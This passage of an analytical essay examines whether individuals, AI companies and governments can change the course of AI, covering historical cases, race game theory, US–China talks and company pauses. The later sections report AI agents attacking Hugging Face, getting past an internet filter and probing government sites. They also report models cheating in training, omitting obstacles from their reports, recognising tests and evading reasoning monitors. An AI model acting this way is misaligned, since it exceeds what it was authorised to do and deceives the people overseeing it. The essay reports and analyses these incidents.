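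The larger claim is that this secrecy slowed the German bomb project. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead, which was very scarce. According to this argument, if Fermi had published, Bothe would have found his mistake and Germany might have built a reactor.

That is plausible, but the claim depends on more than a corrected measurement. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had already suggested that impurities were the problem, and the army may have thought pure graphite too expensive. German leaders would also have had to fund a bomb, and *Are you really in a race?* notes that they decided against a full project in 1942. A working reactor might have changed their minds, but they would have had little time to build a bomb before Germany lost the war.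 Ord (2022) points out that chance plays such a large part in developing a technology like this that it might not turn out the same way twice.

Secrecy also had a drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, former Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet scientists could work out the physics for themselves and that secrecy would delay them only slightly.

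Szilard's influence also depended on who had to agree with him. In 1940 he needed only a few colleagues to agree. By July 1945 the government controlled the bomb, and his petition against using it on Japan, which about 70 scientists signed, seems never to have reached President Truman. Szilard had earlier helped to speed the bomb up by drafting the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb and encouraged American research.

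### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

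The alarm and its cause are well established, but the account of Petrov's reasoning comes mostly from Petrov. He is often said to have saved the world, but he had no authority to launch anything, so that is true only if another officer would have reported an attack and Soviet leaders would have fired before radar showed that no missiles were coming. Petrov believed that another officer would have reported an attack. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, while he had a civilian education.

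Suppose another officer had a 50% chance of reporting an attack, and such a report had a 10% chance of leading to a launch. Petrov then lowered the risk of nuclear war that night by five percentage points. If a report had only a 0.1% chance of leading to a launch, he lowered the risk by 0.05 points, which is still an enormous benefit from a single decision. Petrov had that much influence because he happened to be on duty at a point where a mistake could spread quickly. Designers of a warning system can reduce the need for such luck by requiring several independent checks.

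### OpenAI's release of ChatGPT

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) search the history of today's AI for "leverage nodes", decisions where a small change had large effects later. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Google treated the release as an emergency and announced a rival, Bard, in February.

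OpenAI could have waited to release ChatGPT, but much of what followed was already under way. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the release can't have caused that model. Newspapers had reported in October that Microsoft was in talks to invest more in OpenAI. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, and Anthropic had a working chatbot. If OpenAI had waited, one of these companies would probably have released something similar within a year or so.

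It is less certain that a rival's chatbot would have had the same effect as quickly. OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models for months without much public excitement, and the size of ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI itself. Companies that could have built such a chatbot didn't know how popular it would be. If they had found out later, the money for larger data centres might have come later too.

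The release might have had different effects if another company had made it, more so than if it had come at another time. Google earned most of its money from advertising on its search engine, which a good chatbot might undermine, and it had a reputation to protect. If Google had gone first, it might have moved more slowly, and investors might have put less money into start-ups. But Google could also pay for its own data centres and might have dominated the field. The release influenced who led the industry and how fast it grew, but it is hard to believe that it determined whether anyone would build very capable AI.

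Even if releasing ChatGPT brought dangerous AI closer, waiting would not necessarily have been safer. The release also made politicians and the public pay attention, and the best-known call for a pause came less than four months later. If OpenAI had kept its chatbot private for another year while training better models, the public debate would have started later, when laboratories already had more capable models.

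### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board did not decide when to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, one of its members, later said that it learned of the release from Twitter. A year after the release, on 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, because a non-profit controlled the company and their duty was to its mission, not to investors. But they gave almost no warning to Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, and they gave staff few details of what Altman had done. Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya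 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director.

Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board. The directors couldn't make the staff stay, and Microsoft had the computers and the licence to OpenAI's technology that the staff would need to continue elsewhere. If the board had refused to reinstate him, many of the same people might have gone on building similar models inside Microsoft, without a non-profit board overseeing them.

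The employees' letter is weak evidence that Altman was indispensable, because many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. The outcome may also have been less certain than it looks now, since fewer employees might have signed if the directors had published their evidence on the first day or won over Microsoft beforehand. OpenAI's founders had set up the non-profit so that its directors could put safety ahead of profit. To do that in a dispute, the directors would have needed enough employees willing to stay after an unpopular decision, or a law that stopped the work from moving to another company.

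## Whether rivals can hold back together

OpenAI's directors had little power over Sam Altman in 2023, because he and most of the staff could have carried on the same work at Microsoft. A developer that slows down alone has a similar problem, since its rivals can carry on without it. Several rivals might still be able to slow down together, but that depends largely on how much each would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice.

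### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. These illustrative numbers show what each outcome is worth to the developer making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each developer values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the rival holds back at 3, racing while the rival also races at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Both like mutual restraint best, but holding back is risky because the rival may race. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag, though any of them could leave to catch a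 hare. Two developers in a stag hunt may race although neither wants to, because neither trusts the other enough.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market or the world. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back. So both race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 they would get by both holding back. Competition does remove choice in this case, and promises don't help.

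In the stag hunt, a developer that quickly notices its rival racing can start again before it falls far behind. Early detection might therefore raise the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, which would lower the threshold for *p* from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same improvement doesn't make holding back the better choice, because racing is still worth one point more at every value of *p*. Detection would also have to reduce the reward for racing while the other developer holds back. If the other developer's quick response cut that reward from 5 to 3.5, holding back would be the better choice when *p* was above two thirds.

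Rivals can also hold back because they expect to compete again. A developer that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains one point, but loses two in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. Cheating leaves the developer no better off if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. AI companies compete again with each generation of models. But if recursive self-improvement allowed one company to win for good, there would be no later round in which to punish it.

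Restraint becomes harder with more players. If a company has four rivals and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 66% (0.9⁴). That is slightly too low for holding back to be the company's better choice in the original stag hunt.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman treated safety as a matter of degree in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so a very capable team can be more cautious and still win. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where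 *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*)

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, again up to 1, which is just reckless enough to stop the second team from rushing past. With μ set at 1, these formulas imply the following chances of disaster:

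| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can too. Teams give up nearly all their caution when they know they are neck and neck, but choose an intermediate level when they don't know how close the race is.

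The model has only one round and doesn't let rivals make agreements, and nobody has measured enmity between real companies. But the model suggests that rivals can reduce the danger by making it less bad to come second. OpenAI tried something like this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to building general AI first.

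### Which game AI resembles

Which game a government thinks it is playing depends on what it expects from racing alone. If it expects very capable AI to give it lasting military superiority, it will see a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks that whoever races ahead will probably lose control of the system, racing alone is worth much less, and it will see a stag hunt or have no wish to race at all. In Grace's simple game, the answer likewise depended on the chance of doom. So two governments with the same technology and the same intelligence reports could believe they are playing different games.

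The best American models appear to be only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is consistent with Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

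A developer with a short lead can quickly lose it by holding back alone, but it also gains less by racing alone, because its rival will soon have the same capabilities. A seven-month lead matters a great deal only if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo, such as disabling the follower's data centres or starting a round of self-improvement that the follower never catches up with. Nobody knows whether that is possible. If it isn't, AI looks more like a stag hunt than many politicians assume.

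Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, increase the number of competitors that would have to hold back. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that these models lagged the best ones by about three months on average. A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so an agreement can cover only open models that haven't been released yet. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved to cheaper models such as the Chinese Kimi K3. If American companies held back alone, they might lose customers before they lost their technical lead.

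Followers may depend on the leaders' models, though. Amodei has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If he is right, a leader that stops releasing better models also slows the companies that copy it, so it gives up less ground by holding back alone than the short leads suggest. Outsiders can't tell how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

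### What rivals can check

Negotiators usually limit what they can count. The SALT agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile launchers, because satellites could photograph them. It didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. Negotiators of an AI agreement would also be tempted to limit what they can count, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

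To find that out, someone has to look at the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips fit the training run that the developer had declared. They wouldn't need to check many. If a country secretly uses 10,000 of its million registered chips for a banned run, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the method can't find unregistered chips, and it fails if the owner can forge the snapshots.

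Better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips, much as extra warheads make an arsenal more powerful without more missiles, so MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. Rival companies in the same country can verify more about each other than rival governments can. Staff move between them, a court can demand their records, and outside evaluators could compare what several companies do. An agreement among American companies therefore looks easier to verify than one between the United States and China. A rule on large training runs also looks easier to verify than one on research.

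### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. These limits would take better algorithms into account.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

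log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, this comes to 0.84. Perplexity is *e*⁰·⁸⁴, or about 2.3, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki published years of OpenAI's internal scores. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists what the company's models could do at each level. The third column of this table uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

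| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An upgraded model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing maths problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises in the next range and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in training methods in quick succession, faster than monitoring can improve. Developers would therefore agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model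 writes out as it works.

He lists four weaknesses of perplexity himself, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Predicting text isn't a task anyone cares about. The score ignores gains made after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that made recent models much more capable. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest possible score, and progress will look slower as models approach it.

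The neglect of later training matters most. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have built nearly everything that OpenAI released up to late 2025. Mowshowitz adds that the figures may be flawed, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a score per token can get worse even if the model hasn't. He also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

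Other companies' figures would be easier to compare if an outside body kept a secret collection of new texts, tested everyone's models on it and scored them per character. This test would detect gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. It would need to be used alongside tests of what finished models can do, and Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. He hasn't yet named the milestone or the people who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

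Pachocki says that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason for some unease about this kind of openness, because in its 2013 model, knowing where rivals stand can tempt teams in a close race to cut corners. Information about safety would have a different effect, because in the stag hunt a company that can see its rivals holding back has more reason to do the same. OpenAI has so far revealed more about how capable its models are than about what would make the company stop.

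Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises. They want limits, raised over time, on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become, because people could lose control of even a well-behaved system. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost".

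Altman and Brockman are describing a stag hunt, in which OpenAI would hold back if it could be sure the others would too. They may be sincere, but a company that planned to race would also have reason to publish the same statement, since it commits the company to little and might persuade others to slow down. The perplexity scores are better evidence, because publishing them gave something away. A commitment to a specific number, binding on OpenAI once named rivals accepted the same number, would be better still, because anyone could see which rivals had refused.

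### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. They are almost identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI".

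An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's report, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that it might apply when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The channel would not limit training, but it would give officials practice in telling each other awkward facts, which any later limit would require. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

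Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy to make, because commanders on both sides want to stay in charge, and neither country can easily check whether the other keeps it.

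BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent's account does not confirm that wording, and the Chinese government spoke only of greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at the summit. Trump told the regional conference in the same city that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist regulation" that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (quotation translated from Ukrainian). None of the reported agreements limits what either country's companies may train.

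China was hostile to pacing from the start. After Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Yet on 14 September China published a new safety framework that warned of recursive self-improvement and of technology developing beyond human control, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports. Chinese officials seem to object less to the warnings about AI than to the proposed terms for pacing it.

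The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose the United States is ahead of China and both stop where they are. The United States keeps its lead, so mutual restraint may still be worth 4 to it. China would be stuck in second place and might value mutual restraint at only 2.5. If racing alone is worth 3, China does better by racing whatever the United States does. So a freeze can be a stag hunt for the leader while giving the follower no reason to cooperate. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan in 1946.

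Amodei wants to cooperate with China on pacing and also to keep advanced chips away from it. There is a case for this in the 2013 model, where a leader with a longer lead takes more care. But safety in that model depends on the lead divided by enmity, so controls that doubled both would leave the leader just as reckless. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, which now cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, in which case the controls may gain meaningful time. They also make it harder to offer China anything it wants other than an end to the controls.

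### Britain's bid for a G20 compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that controlling AI would be his main goal when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants the group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit that November. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

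Burnham proposes that people stay in control of AI systems, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and that the public benefits from AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Those standards may be the most useful part, because governments could use them to measure models in the same way long before they agree on any limit.

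An enforceable compact would need the United States, which has most of the leading companies and a president who rejects global rules. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. Timing is another difficulty, since the summit isn't until 27 and 28 November 2027 and Burnham himself says the world can't wait that long. If Pachocki's warning about 2027 is right, governments could sign the compact after the advances they wanted to prepare for.

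### China, antitrust law and the charge of freezing the race

American opponents of a slowdown mostly worry about losing to China. In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. The worry about China is a good argument against a long American pause that China doesn't match, which is the square worth 0 in the table. It is a weaker argument against a limit that both countries accept and can check. Defenders of a joint limit still have to explain how they would catch a government that signed and then cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

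Companies that want to act together without waiting for governments must consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build better products looks very much like one. Such a promise may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an engineers' society couldn't justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition itself was dangerous because it would lead to unsafe buildings. There are good reasons for the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and so slowing the spread of a technology that protected people.

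The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes Altman as saying that developers needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. He is probably right about publishing scores, agreeing on how to measure them or adopting a limit independently. A binding agreement among competitors to stop at a certain score would carry much more antitrust risk, unless Congress required or exempted it.

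Opponents also suspect that the leaders want to stop the race while they are ahead. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of trying to slow China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. The suspicion is reasonable, even though Beijing has its own interest in raising it. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic from inside the United States.

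Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Chip controls are meant to lengthen the American lead, and Amodei says so openly. A common limit on capability would at first shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader would have to stop while its rivals could catch up. OpenAI would give up part of its lead under Pachocki's plan. But once several companies had reached the limit, none could win customers with a much better model, and those with the most customers and data centres would have the advantage until the limit changed. Newcomers with better ideas, who aren't the ones proposing the limits, would lose the most.

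## What AI companies' own decisions have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have each held something back on their own while governments and rivals discuss shared limits. These decisions test the idea that developers can change the course of AI. A company that holds back may prevent an activity, only delay it, move it (for example, by keeping a model for its own staff and a few partners), or continue it much as before under a new name. Outsiders often struggle to tell which has happened because they can see when a company releases a model but not when it trains one.

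### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would need stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse before releasing one. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

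Within eight months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. The race-to-the-top theory predicts this, though both companies might have written theirs anyway.

The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests. The policy changed how Anthropic released the model, but there is no public sign that it changed the release date. Anthropic also writes the standards itself, and in the same month it made its level 3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by some of its own employees.

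Anthropic announced no pause in training under the policy in nearly two and a half years. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It committed instead to publishing plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

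Publishing the reports let outsiders check them. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI research done by AI. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could do all of the research itself, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also concluded that Anthropic's next public report, from August, "overall understates" how much the company's work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Findings like these can embarrass Anthropic, but METR has no power to make the company stop.

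### Two models kept from the public

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The decision delayed Anthropic's own product by about a year, but the boom in chatbots by a few months at most.

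The second case was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic called too dangerous for the public because of its skill at hacking. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests how large that lead was. It estimates from a graph that Mythos scored about eight points above the company's previous best model on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic had earlier needed about six months to gain that much.

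The public could see that Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale, and the partners who used it to look for software flaws knew what it could do. This makes it one of the better-documented cases of a company holding back a model, though outsiders can't check how much money Anthropic lost by doing so. Anthropic did not fully control access, since an unauthorised group got in on the day it announced the model.

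Withholding a model from customers for four months gives defenders time to repair their software before criminals can buy access. But the delay does little if the main danger is recursive self-improvement, because the developer can still use the model to build its successor while nobody else has anything as good.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI restricted its own research as well as its releases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the restrictions to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

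| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Other research, and soon a more limited way to run code |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
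| From late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models |

OpenAI closely monitors reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, because the model often has tools and may learn to cheat. Before July, this monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a possible serious breach and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

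The August measures didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had redesigned its networks so that one breach should not give an agent access to the internet. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the broader pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By mid-November OpenAI had resumed training, but only after cutting off its models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

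Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how long and how extensive these pauses were. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it had an obvious reason to look careful. But it also had to tell investors and customers about unwelcome delays, and the second pause meant admitting that the August fixes had not been enough.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what a user had authorised, or at telling the user what it had done. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation.

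OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few weeks after its predecessor was due. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

It is less clear that GPT-6.2 is safer. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the shelved model. Mowshowitz adds that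 unchanged scores may mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because more capable models need to be better aligned.

The wait hurt OpenAI somewhat commercially. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by the time GPT-6.2 came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 points, compared with 60 for Gemini and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI remained competitive despite the wait, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company must release every model as soon as it can.

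### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no security incident prompted the decision.

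Smaller research projects continued while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The transfers may matter more than the delay because they can last long after January.

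Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may not use the model for work meant to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security research if the company judges it safe to use internally. The wait is supposed to give people time to study the model before researchers use it to help build the next one.

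The exemption could be hard to apply. Suppose researchers use a new model to find out why an older one cheats on programming tests. Fixing the fault would make the older model more trustworthy and probably better at programming. A strict manager would postpone the project for two weeks, while a lenient one would call it safety research and start immediately.

### Whether anyone can check the delay

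Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case in detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed as a business risk that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Five weeks later, after the shares had started trading, Amodei presented what seems to be the same delay as an act of responsibility.

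The prospectus makes the essay look less generous, but it also makes the delay more credible. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic postponed something. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher, WPXI reports, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

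In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, a reader called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training. This suspicion fits METR's finding that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company with three new models loses less by starting the next one late. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answers that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise. That is reasonable, but many employees might not consider a pause fake just because it suited the company's schedule.

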